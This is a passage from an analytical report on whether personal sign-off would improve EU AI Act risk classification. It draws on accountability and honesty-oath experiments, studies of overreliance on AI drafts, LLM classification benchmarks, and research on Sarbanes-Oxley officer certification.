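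The first two rows answer questions that Schnitzer's participants found difficult, and the last three answer questions that appliedAI raised in 2023. A signer who reads the draft should therefore make fewer mistakes on these questions.

Other distinctions still call for judgement. Freshfields explains that a tool that improves work a human has already finished can fall outside the high-risk class, but only if it is not meant to produce a materially different result. Two honest signers could disagree about what "materially" means. A tool that looks for unusual patterns in past hiring decisions can also fall outside the class, unless it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The answer to the question that nine of Schnitzer's participants singled out still depends on the procedures in each product law.

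No known test has measured whether people classify AI systems more accurately with the European Commission's guidelines, which were not final at the last check. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a six-question checklist on its help site for companies, still referred readers to the draft.

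### AI tools as a source of help

A signer who lacks the knowledge to classify a system could ask an AI tool. The classifier in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* did fairly well on high-risk scenarios but much worse on the lower risk levels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high risk, 0.65 for limited risk and 0.45 for minimal risk. It correctly classified only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and rated the other 70 or so too high. The published figures imply that it placed most of these one level too high, at limited risk.

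Fear of liability cannot explain those errors, because the classifier was software. One possible cause is the prompt, which asked for a rationale covering potential misuse and civil liberties, although the Act's levels depend mainly on intended purpose and specific rules. Schnitzer's participants made a similar mistake when they thought about misuse. If human signers chose too many high levels, some of the excess could also come from misunderstanding the Act's criteria. A researcher would need a comparison group without signatures to find out how much of the excess was defensive.

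The benchmark is a weak guide to how much such tools can help today. Its developers ran one small language model as a demonstration, and stronger models may well do better. The 339 scenarios are also tidier than real files. Another model wrote each one to illustrate a level it had been given, and that level served as the correct answer.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested a different skill, answering questions about the Act. They put 110 questions, most written by experts, to five assistants built for regulatory work and three off-the-shelf systems. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently beat the off-the-shelf ones, so a signer cannot assume that a product sold for compliance will give better answers than a general one. Some questions concern classification, such as which provisions to read when a contractor adapts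 an AI system for a region's gas supply and puts its own brand on it. With a correct answer, the signer knows where to look, but she still has to establish what the system does.

### Whether a signature would make people ask

Signing a form can at most give the signer a reason to find out what "safety component" means or which product laws require an outside assessment. The closest evidence on whether people do find out comes from Schnitzer and colleagues, whose tool offered the contact details of an expert. Participants rated this the most helpful form of support in the questionnaire, but only 6 of the 67 unobserved participants (8.96%) clicked to see the details. At least 15 of the 21 who reported difficulty therefore did not use the tool to find an expert. The researchers warn that people who are unsure may go ahead with an answer that could be wrong.

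The log would not have recorded anyone who phoned a colleague, and some difficulties may have been too small to justify a call. Still, if many people who need help don't ask for it, requiring a signature could change their behaviour. No participants had to sign, so the study cannot show whether signers would contact the expert or simply choose "high-risk" to be safe.

Having to sign is also more likely to prompt questions from people who know they are unsure. The engineer who applies the Machinery Regulation's definition has no doubts, and he could sign in good faith after reading the whole file. To catch his mistake, a company would need a reviewer who knows both definitions, or a form on which he has to state which one he used.

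A direct test would have practitioners classify the same AI systems, require a random half of the practitioners to sign their classifications, record who sought help, and compare the answers with an expert panel's. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that accountability makes people look for more information has to come from experiments on other tasks.

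## Experiments on accountability, signing and approving others' work

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 that compared people who expected to justify their judgments with people who did not. The most common finding in this field is that accountable people take longer to decide. Time measures effort, and more effort does not always produce a better answer. A signer who spends another hour on a file may use it to learn what the product does, or to write a memo that protects her if she is wrong.

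### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, examined when accountability reduces errors of judgment, has no effect, or makes them worse. They concluded that it helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their answers. Because people can't guess what will please such an audience, they look for objections before anyone else can raise them.

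*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) had earlier tested part of this account. Participants gave their thoughts and opinions on political issues, either anonymously or expecting to explain themselves to an audience whose politics they knew or did not know. People who knew the audience's politics, and had not yet committed themselves, shifted their stated opinions towards it. Those who expected an audience but did not know its politics thought in more complex ways and criticised their own views. Once people had committed themselves to a position, they spent most of their effort defending it. The experiment measured opinions and the complexity of people's reasoning, but it could not measure accuracy because political questions have no agreed correct answer.

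The head of product at the hiring-software company may be in the worst of these positions. She knows that her chief executive wants the ranking tool on sale by spring, and if she has already told customers that it will be exempt, she also has that claim to defend. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend time with their pollsters to find out what the public thinks. A manager can find out what her boss thinks in one conversation. She would probably think harder if she knew, before opening the file, that she would have to explain the classification to an outside lawyer who had not seen the proposed level.

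According to a National Academies chapter on analysts' accountability, being held accountable can change either what analysts say they think or how they think. In the first case, a signer might write "high-risk" because an auditor is watching, while still believing the tool is exempt.

Lerner and Tetlock also identified errors that accountability cannot fix. It helps when people would have got the answer right by paying closer attention to the material, but not when they never learned the relevant rule, such as the AI Act's definition of "safety component". Accountability can do harm when a file contains irrelevant details that look important, because people who expect questions try to use everything they have read. They also favour options that are easy to defend. In a scheme with several risk levels, they could hedge by choosing a middle level that fits the product badly.

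Pressure from an audience can affect even experienced professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from the account, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. In a software company, a product manager may feel answerable to the sales team and a lawyer to the compliance department. Their signatures on a form could then record their departments' positions without either person having examined the file more closely.

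Results are somewhat more encouraging for people whose job is to check others. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision time and recall of the facts, and they did not give too much weight to what they had read last. These results measure effort and quality of reasoning. A regulator who remembers the file better is more likely to be right, but the experiment's summary does not report how often the final judgments were correct.

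Accountability can also make people more cautious. In *The Role of Accountability in Auditors Judgment Quality*, Etemadi and Jabari asked 84 auditors to set materiality, the size above which an error in a company's accounts matters to readers. Some auditors stayed anonymous, some expected a review, some had to justify their answer, and some expected feedback. Those under more pressure spent longer on the task and wrote longer explanations. According to the paper's English abstract, auditors who had to justify themselves or expected feedback made more conservative and less variable judgments at the planning stage of an audit. The Persian abstract reports no increase in caution at that stage, but does report one later, when auditors evaluate their findings. In either case, a more cautious materiality judgment resembles a lower threshold in the signal detection model.

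### Answering for the method or for the result

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish two ways an organisation can hold people accountable. Under pure process accountability, people answer for how they did the task, with little regard to how well it turned out. Under outcome accountability, they answer for the result. If a process rule applied to the ranking tool, the signer would answer for whether she read the design documents and found out what customers do with the scores. Under an outcome rule, she would answer only for whether she chose the correct level.

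Laboratory research long favoured process accountability, in which people answer for their method rather than their results. One explanation is that this lets them change their minds without admitting failure, whereas answering only for results makes them feel threatened and defend their earlier choices. However, these experiments were usually short and gave people few chances to learn from their mistakes.

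In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Over ten months, participants could make forecasts on up to 137 geopolitical questions and update them as events unfolded. Forecasters in the process group received monthly feedback on how they compared with others, based on a score that combined subjective ratings with behaviour that had predicted accuracy in the past.

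The researchers measured accuracy directly and found that accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew during the tournament. But the process group shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast better. People who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

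This is good evidence that accountability can improve accuracy, but risk classification mostly lacks the feedback that the tournament provided. Each tournament question eventually had an answer, so forecasters learned within months whether they had been right. A signer may classify three products a year and never hear whether an authority agrees with her. If she hears only about products she classified too low, she will learn under outcome accountability to choose the higher level.

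A process rule avoids that problem, but a company would first have to find out which habits lead to correct classifications, or it may reward people for producing long memos. The tournament's organisers already knew which habits went with accurate forecasts and built their process score partly on them.

### Signing at the top of a form

For years, the best-known evidence that a signature can make people more honest was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman. They reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

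The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, in which people did a paid task, reported their own earnings on a tax form, and claimed travel expenses. It also described a field experiment covering 13,488 policies at an American car insurer, which asked customers for their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 10.3%. Drivers usually have a reason to understate their mileage, so the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

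Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five of the original authors, could not reproduce the effect in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. Across six studies with 5,794 participants, people cheated about as much when they signed first as when they signed last. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, but found none.

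Kristal and colleagues also noticed in the insurance data that, before the experiment began, cars in the group that signed at the bottom had on average about 15,000 more miles on their odometers than cars in the other group. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal, so the team suspected a mistake in the assignment. They published the data.

Anonymous researchers then examined the file and presented their evidence on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. The recorded distances were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, so as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 1,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their new odometer readings without any tendency to round them. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and closely matched the other half. The researchers concluded that someone had fabricated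 the data, though they could not tell from the file who. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. In *Clusterfake*, Data Colada's bloggers later separately alleged fraud in the first laboratory experiment.

The retraction and the failed replications remove the evidence that moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top makes people more honest. Kristal and colleagues point out that this does not show that a signature has no effect, because the main comparison was between two groups who both signed.

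They had only a little evidence on signing compared with not signing. In their first study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. There was no difference between people who gave no signature and people who signed at the end. The original paper's first experiment found the same, but that paper is now retracted. In an unpublished experiment by the original team, signing first reduced dishonesty compared with having no declaration. People usually sign a risk classification after filling in the form, so the first two comparisons resemble it most closely, but they are too few to show whether signing makes a difference.

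### Promises compared with no promise

More researchers have tested promises people make before they have a chance to lie. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) describes two government trials with apparently large effects. When the US government added a promise of accuracy to the top of an online form, vendors reported more sales, with a median increase of $445, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter. The British tax authority credited a similar declaration with £200 million in extra revenue over a year, but that declaration warned of penalties and prosecution, so fear of getting caught may explain some of the gain. A tax experiment in Guatemala found no effect, and in one study of student exams, signing a declaration seems to have increased cheating, perhaps because it suggested that cheating was common.

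*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which tested 21 oaths against no oath with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting items and then reported their income, knowing they would pay 35% tax on whatever they reported. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, the share of their true income that people reported. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives results for each wording, including these five conditions.

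| What participants promised | Average tax compliance | Share who reported dishonestly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, after acknowledging that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To give honest information when reporting their final income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

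The most effective wording named exactly what people might lie about. If this result carries over to risk classification, "No customer uses this tool to rank applicants" should work better than "The information above is accurate". The first statement also commits the signer to a fact that someone can check. How participants made the promise mattered much less. The researchers considered the difference in effect between ticking a box and retyping the whole oath too small to be important.

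By contrast, Peer and colleagues had found that copying out a pledge reduced false claims, while reading and agreeing to it mostly had no effect. Their four experiments had more than 5,000 participants, who earned money by saying they had solved number puzzles. In one experiment, adding a first name or initials worked about as well as copying. Two of the four authors had also written the retracted paper, but the team registered its plans in advance and made its data public. The disagreement suggests that a company should not expect much from choosing a handwritten signature over a tick box.

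Typical effects are modest. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced dishonesty by an average of about an eighth of a standard deviation across several studies, though dishonesty rose in one of them. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers sent another player messages about private information. Those who had the chance to sign a truth-telling oath sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.070), although lies that hurt the other player fell more steeply.

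All these experiments measured honesty when people knew the truth. A signer who knows that recruiters rely on the ranking but writes that they do not is in a similar situation, unlike one who has misunderstood the law or never looked at the product.

*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* measured lying and shirking separately. Online workers had to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. Some shirked by not flipping the coin, and some reported ten heads, which happens by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. An oath made workers much less likely to report ten heads but had a negligible effect on shirking. Signing a classification without reading the file is closer to shirking than to lying, so an oath might reduce false statements without reducing this kind of signing.

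### Adding a signature to a name

Oath experiments usually keep participants anonymous, but a classification rule might require a signature and also publish the signer's name. These two requirements can be compared in American audit regulation, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board considered making the engagement partner sign the audit report but ultimately required only the partner's name.

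*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (Blay, Gooden and colleagues, 2019, published in *Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory*) tested a requirement to disclose the auditor's name and a requirement for the auditor to sign the report in a laboratory market for audits. Participants misreported less in their audit reports under either requirement than in a control condition with neither. An earlier working paper on the same experiment adds that the signature reduced misreporting further when the name was already public. The effects came mainly from participants who were more sensitive to social norms, according to a personality questionnaire they completed beforehand.

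This is the most direct evidence that a signature has an effect beyond identifying the person responsible. But it concerns honesty in a simplified market, where the researchers could tell whether a report was false. Real audits involve disputed estimates, demanding clients and the threat of lawsuits, which researchers can study only by following audit partners in the field.

The result about social norms could also count against sign-off. Someone who cares about norms may be more honest in a laboratory where everyone understands that misreporting is wrong, but may feel pressure to read the exemption generously in a company where colleagues regard that as normal.

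### Approving a draft

An executive who signs a risk classification is usually approving someone else's answer. Auditors are in a similar position when they judge a client's figures. In *The effects of source of accountability, knowledge of views, and personal consequences*, Santiago (2006) had auditors judge the value of inventory and receivables (money customers owe a company). The auditors were accountable to either the client or the audit regulator. Those who knew what that party thought of the valuation put in less effort than those who did not.

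The effect on auditors' effort persisted when they faced personal consequences for their decision. This suggests that a penalty may not make signers read a form properly when they already know which answer their boss wants. However, the auditors' judgments did not necessarily move towards the known view, so only the change in effort was clear.

A draft from an AI tool also gives the signer an answer before she starts. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who relied too much on AI suggestions often made more wrong decisions than they would have alone. In other work it describes, people with AI help often did worse than the AI alone, because they followed its advice when their own judgment was better.

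To do worse than the AI, as in that second result, people must have overruled it in some cases where it was right. Following its bad advice cannot fully explain the result, because someone who always followed the AI would do exactly as well as it did.

Suppose an AI tool classifies 85 of 100 systems correctly. An executive who approves every classification also gets 85 right. A careful reviewer who corrects 9 of the 15 errors but makes 4 correct answers wrong gets 90 right. A nervous reviewer who corrects 12 errors but makes 25 correct answers wrong gets only 72 right. The nervous reviewer rejected 37 classifications and the careful one rejected 13, so a company that counted rejections as a sign of diligence would rate the nervous reviewer higher.

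Researchers have had some success in reducing over-reliance on AI by slowing people down. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answered questions with AI advice while the researchers tracked how much they trusted it. When trust was high, a forced pause made participants consider the advice more closely. They relied on it less often when it was wrong, and their final answers were more accurate. When trust was low, the researchers instead showed a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking. Participants still ignored good advice, and their accuracy did not improve.

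The experiment did not vary whether participants had to answer for their decisions. It supports personal sign-off only if signing makes people stop and check, but the auditors in Santiago's study put in less effort even when they had something at stake. A company could instead build the pause into its approval software, so that every signer has to wait whether or not they feel responsible.

Changing the task is another option. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text as their tasks demanded more complex thinking. The experiment measured reliance, and less reliance does not guarantee a better answer. Still, before the signer at the hiring-software company sees the AI's proposed level, the company could ask her to write down what recruiters do with the scores. She could then compare her own account with the draft.

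The company could also measure how closely each signed assessment resembles the AI's draft, using similarity scores like those that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* proposes. A perfect match could mean that the signer approved the draft without reading it, or that they checked it and found nothing to change. To tell which, the company would have to plant errors in some drafts and count how many the signer catches.

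## Studies of executives who certify financial reports

Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its annual and quarterly reports, which other people mostly write. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Their position resembles that of the head of product at the hiring-software company, who receives a form already filled in with a convenient answer. In more than two decades, researchers have learned more about how investors reacted than about whether the numbers became more accurate.

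### What the executives sign

The requirement began as an emergency measure after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. On 27 June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, issued an order to companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. The chief executive and finance chief of each company had to swear that its recent reports were accurate or describe under oath the facts that made them inaccurate. The SEC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours, which is far too little time to recheck the accounts of a company that size. The next day the SEC (2002) published a list of 945 companies and warned that officers would be personally liable for false certifications.

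The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law a month later. Its Section 302 extended certification to companies of every size and required it with each annual and quarterly report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put Section 302 into effect, set the wording, which officers may not change. They also may not have someone else sign under a power of attorney. In paraphrase, the 2002 version reads as follows.

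| What each officer certifies | What the officer answers for |
|---|---|
| I have reviewed this report. | Own conduct |
| Based on my knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact. | The result, as far as the officer knows |
| Based on my knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. | The result, as far as the officer knows |
| We are responsible for procedures that bring important information to us, and we evaluated them in the 90 days before filing. | The process |
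| We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious control weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or key control staff. | Openness towards people who can check |

Because the second and third statements are qualified by "based on my knowledge", an officer who never asked an awkward question could sign them truthfully. Similarly, the head of product could truthfully write that she knows of no recruiter who relies on the ranking, because she has never spoken to one. The fourth statement makes such ignorance less likely by requiring officers to vouch for a system that is supposed to bring them bad news. An AI form could likewise have the signer confirm that sales staff must report how customers use the tool, and that she has checked whether staff do so.

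Officers also cannot rely on compliance with accounting rules alone because, according to the SEC, accounts that follow every rule may still fail to present the company fairly. An equivalent statement for AI would cover what the product does in practice as well as whether its description fits an exemption.

Section 906 of the Act adds criminal penalties for officers who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements. The maximum is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if they do so willfully, according to the statute as reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. An honest mistake is not a crime in either case. Civil liability already existed, and the SEC acknowledged in its rule that officers who signed company reports were already liable for false statements in them. The Act's main additions were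 the criminal penalties, the fixed wording of the certification, and the duties about internal procedures.

### Almost nobody refused

Most of the companies under the June order had until 14 August 2002 to respond. Griffin (2003), in a study with David Lont, found that 631 of 695 companies met the deadline. Only 334 certifications clearly satisfied the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day, and the others needed further analysis or information. Nearly all the companies eventually signed. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, traced the statements of 833 companies and found that 816 used exactly the required form. Twelve made formal errors, such as sending only one signature, and five explained why they could not certify.

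When 98% of companies certify their accounts, certification does little to distinguish the sound companies from the rest, particularly if the others are already known to be in trouble. Hirtle (2003) reports in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that every company that failed to certify by the August deadline was either bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. Griffin and Lont add that the first certifications did not lead to a wave of corrected accounts. The accounts may have been mostly sound, or 25 hours of checking may not have been enough to find their problems.

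### What share prices reveal

The earliest studies were event studies, in which researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then calculate how far they departed from that pattern on the day of an event. This difference is called the abnormal return. If certification made investors trust a company's reported profits more, its abnormal return should have been positive on the day its executives certified them.

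In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies with the August deadline and found no such rise. They concluded that certification was a "non-event", since share prices did not react whether or not companies had certified by the deadline. Haslem's explanation, in Yeager's *FSU researcher*, a university news story, was that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad.

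Griffin and Lont disputed both the method and the conclusion. They argued that most companies that missed the deadline were merely late, so comparing them with those that met it would reveal little. Bhattacharya and his co-authors had also measured volatility against a baseline that included some of the days on which they expected unusual movements, which made those movements harder to detect.

Griffin and Lont instead measured unsigned returns at 645 companies, counting a fall of 2% against the market the same as a rise of 2%, so their results can show that investors reacted but not whether they approved. Shares moved more than usual when the June order took effect, when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, and when the SEC proposed to extend certification to all companies. They also moved more around filings made on 14 August, but not around filings on other days. The August result became borderline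 (p = 0.06) after the researchers removed movements common to each industry. Griffin told the SEC that the movements reflected uncertainty, partly about what compliance would cost.

Banks seem to have been an exception to the null result. Hirtle studied 40 large bank holding companies, all of which certified on time. The first two certified on 31 July, and their shares rose by more than 2% beyond what the market would predict. Shares of the banks that had yet to certify also rose that day, by roughly 0.5% to 0.75%, perhaps because investors expected them to certify too. Adding each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day gives an average gain of 0.85% to 1%. The average gain on the certification days alone was small and could have been due to chance, so the result depends on adding the 31 July returns.

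Because 31 July was also the day after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the gains could have been a general reaction to the Act. That is less likely because Hirtle found no gain among the 25 next-largest banks, which the June order did not cover. The gains were also larger at banks with more business and property loans, whose quality outsiders find hard to judge, and at banks that the two main rating agencies had rated differently. Investors apparently valued the signature most at banks that were hard to assess from outside.

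Hirtle also found that in the five quarters after certification, analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings converged more for the 40 banks than for the 25 comparison banks. But by then Section 302 required the smaller listed banks to certify as well, which weakens the comparison. If signing itself had narrowed the forecasts, it should have done so in both groups.

Two later studies reported gains beyond banking. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reports positive abnormal returns for companies that certified by the deadline. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell these companies' shares also narrowed, a common sign that investors feel less at a disadvantage to insiders. The gains were larger at companies under investigation, companies with aggressive revenue accounting, and clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Bai and colleagues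 also report gains, but their figures are hard to believe because the average standardised return is 125, on a scale where values beyond 3 would be rare if certification had no effect.

Even a clear gain in share prices would show that investors believed the numbers, not that the numbers were accurate. Shares rise if investors believe a chief executive who swears to false accounts, and they don't move if investors already knew the accounts were right. The June order is a particularly poor test of accuracy because it applied to reports that companies had already filed. Signing could improve those reports only if it led someone to correct them, and few companies made corrections.

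### Whether the accounts changed

It is hard to test the law's effect by comparing the number of false accounts before and after it. *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley* (Engebretson and Meier, 2011) points out that companies do not announce that they are publishing false accounts, and that a misstatement can stay hidden for years. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs in the accounts themselves.

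Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that after the Act, companies made less use of discretionary estimates that raised profits, and included bad news in their results faster than good news. Profit depends partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Accountants call reporting conservative when it recognises likely losses sooner than likely gains.

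In the threshold model, executives seem to have lowered the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a loss, which is the nearest parallel in accounting to overclassification. But nobody knows each company's true profit, so the study cannot show how much of the new caution was excessive. Some of it may have corrected earlier optimism, because the change came just after a series of scandals about inflated profits.

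The parallel is also imperfect in two ways that affect the signer's incentives. First, the effect of cautious accounting on profit tends to reverse. If a company sets aside $4 million for unpaid bills and loses only $2 million, the other $2 million is added to profit in a later year, whereas an unnecessary high-risk label keeps costing money until someone removes it. Second, accounts that understate profit can be as false in law as accounts that overstate it, but the AI Act's fine for misclassification applies only when a provider classifies a system too low. A signer who mainly fears legal penalties therefore has more reason to be cautious than a finance chief does.

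Companies may also have found new ways to make their results look better. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that manipulation through accounting estimates fell after the Act, while manipulation through business decisions rose. A company can increase this quarter's profit by cutting research spending or by offering discounts that bring sales forward. The accounts may then be accurate even though the business is worse off. An AI company could respond to sign-off by removing the feature that makes a tool high-risk, which would serve the law's purpose, or by redesigning the tool just enough to fit an exemption while recruiters go on using it as before.

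*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) comes closer to measuring a miss rate. Section 404 of the Act requires management to classify the company's internal controls, the checks that should prevent accounting errors, as effective or not. The same executives certify the annual report that contains this classification. Rice and Weber examined what companies had originally reported when they later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness, so most had classified their controls too favourably even though their executives had signed the certification.

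The sample contains only companies whose weak controls led to errors that somebody eventually found, so the share of misses among all companies with weak controls could be higher or lower. Rice and Weber also had no comparison group of companies whose executives didn't sign, so their result shows that misses can remain common under personal certification but not whether certification reduced them.

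### Too many changes at once

Even if accounts did improve after 2002, certification would not be the only likely cause. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and increased criminal penalties, and its Section 404 later required outside auditors to examine the internal controls of larger companies. Arthur Andersen's collapse gave the remaining audit firms a reason to be stricter regardless of the law, and investors were widely distrustful. Section 302 itself combined a signature with new duties to maintain and evaluate procedures, so even a study that separated the section's effect from that of the rest of the Act could not show how much the signature itself contributed.

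The effects of certification and Section 404 can be partly separated because companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were at first exempt from Section 404, although their executives still had to certify. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, used this difference to study who takes the blame when accounts prove wrong. They took each company's first restatement (a correction of earlier accounts) between 1997 and 2006 and checked whether the company replaced its chief executive within a year.

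After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies exempt from some of its rules became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while companies subject to the whole Act became 26% less likely. Pozner and colleagues think complying with the full set of rules made a company look respectable, which protected its chief executive, while exempt companies had to dismiss someone to show they were serious. They found no such difference for finance chiefs, who have more direct control over the accounts. This supports the idea that the dismissals were partly for show.

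The comparison is imperfect because control audits of larger companies began only with financial years ending after mid-November 2004, so neither group had them for the first two years of the "after" period. The study also measures dismissals, not errors. Still, it suggests that the personal risk of signing depends on the controls and audits behind the signature. If the hiring-software company has an elaborate, externally reviewed classification process, that process may protect the head of product when a classification turns out to be wrong. She would then have less reason to check the file than the wording above her signature implies.

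### Signatures underneath the signature

The chief executive of a multinational company cannot inspect every invoice in every subsidiary, so many companies use sub-certification. The head of each division signs a statement about that division's figures, often after collecting similar statements from the managers below, and the chief executive signs last. The SEC let companies design their own procedures rather than requiring sub-certification, and recommended that they have a committee to decide what they needed to disclose.

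Sub-certification could make more people careful, since it asks the people who know the answer. An engineer who has to sign that the job-description tool does not choose qualifications will notice if it has started choosing them. The experiments on honesty oaths also supported using specific statements like this.

Having managers below the chief executive sign too could also spread blame. The chief executive certifies the report based on what she knows, so the managers' signed assurances help her show that she had no reason to doubt the figures. The managers may treat their own forms as a formality because several more people will sign after them. Suppose ten managers each check their figures properly nine times out of ten, independently. All ten will have checked properly only about 35% of the time, but the chief executive will receive ten signatures every time and can't tell from the forms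 which managers checked.

The SEC has not always accepted a colleague's assurances as a defence. In an early case, a chief executive relied on a 27-year-old executive vice president whose job included checking filings before senior management received them. Securities lawyers took the SEC's complaint as a warning that a certifying officer needs more than a colleague's word. A signer who asks how the colleague checked the filing, and looks at a few of the underlying records, has a better defence and is more likely to find an error.

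No known study compares the accuracy of accounts at companies with and without sub-certification. The evidence on the broader question of whether officer certification improves reporting is opinion. Engebretson and Meier surveyed accounting teachers, public accountants, internal auditors, bankers and financial analysts about officer certification. Their questions included whether executives can know what is happening at all their operations, and whether certification would lead them to shield their personal assets. Bankers had little confidence that the requirement would improve reporting, while teachers were much more positive. The bankers' doubts deserve some attention because bankers rely on company accounts when they lend, but neither group's answers were a count of errors.

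### How rarely the SEC uses the certification rule

How much executives fear prison terms of up to 20 years depends on enforcement. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) reviewed the SEC's use of the rule that implements Section 302. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they count fewer than two dozen actions under the rule against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. By comparison, the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year and 583 the year after.

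The rule covers careless certification as well as deliberate lies. In more than 20 years, however, the SEC had never brought a case based solely on a negligent certification, and had apparently brought only one based solely on a knowingly false one. It usually added the certification charge to a fraud case it was bringing anyway. *SOX 302 Certifications* (Zito, 2020), a law-firm review of five years of cases, also found that the SEC was reluctant to act without an underlying fraud or major accounting irregularity. Most of the executives the SEC pursued ran small companies. According to Steinberg and Steinberg, action against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, was "nearly nonexistent".

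The SEC has since brought fewer accounting and auditing actions overall. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts ten in 2025, down 68% from 2024 and about a fifth of the average for the previous eight years.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 4,000 companies each file four reports a year with two signatures per report, and that one in 200 of these 32,000 certifications is false, or 160 in total. If the SEC brings five certification cases a year, each against one officer, a false certification has about a 3% chance of leading to a case. In the earlier model, the signer lost one unit by choosing a high-risk label. At that rate, she would ignore an eight-unit penalty and would have a reason to choose "high" only if the penalty exceeded 32 units.

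Apart from this rule, the SEC can charge executives with fraud directly, shareholders can sue them, and boards can dismiss them. The low number of cases could also mean that certification works and few executives sign false reports, although *Unflexed Muscle* attributes it to the SEC's choices. Either way, Sarbanes-Oxley is weak evidence about what happens when regulators punish careless signatures, because they have hardly ever done so on that ground alone. The pattern of cases also suggests that, under a similar AI rule, a start-up's founder could face a greater risk of punishment than an executive at a large technology company whose systems affect far more people.

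### The British alternative

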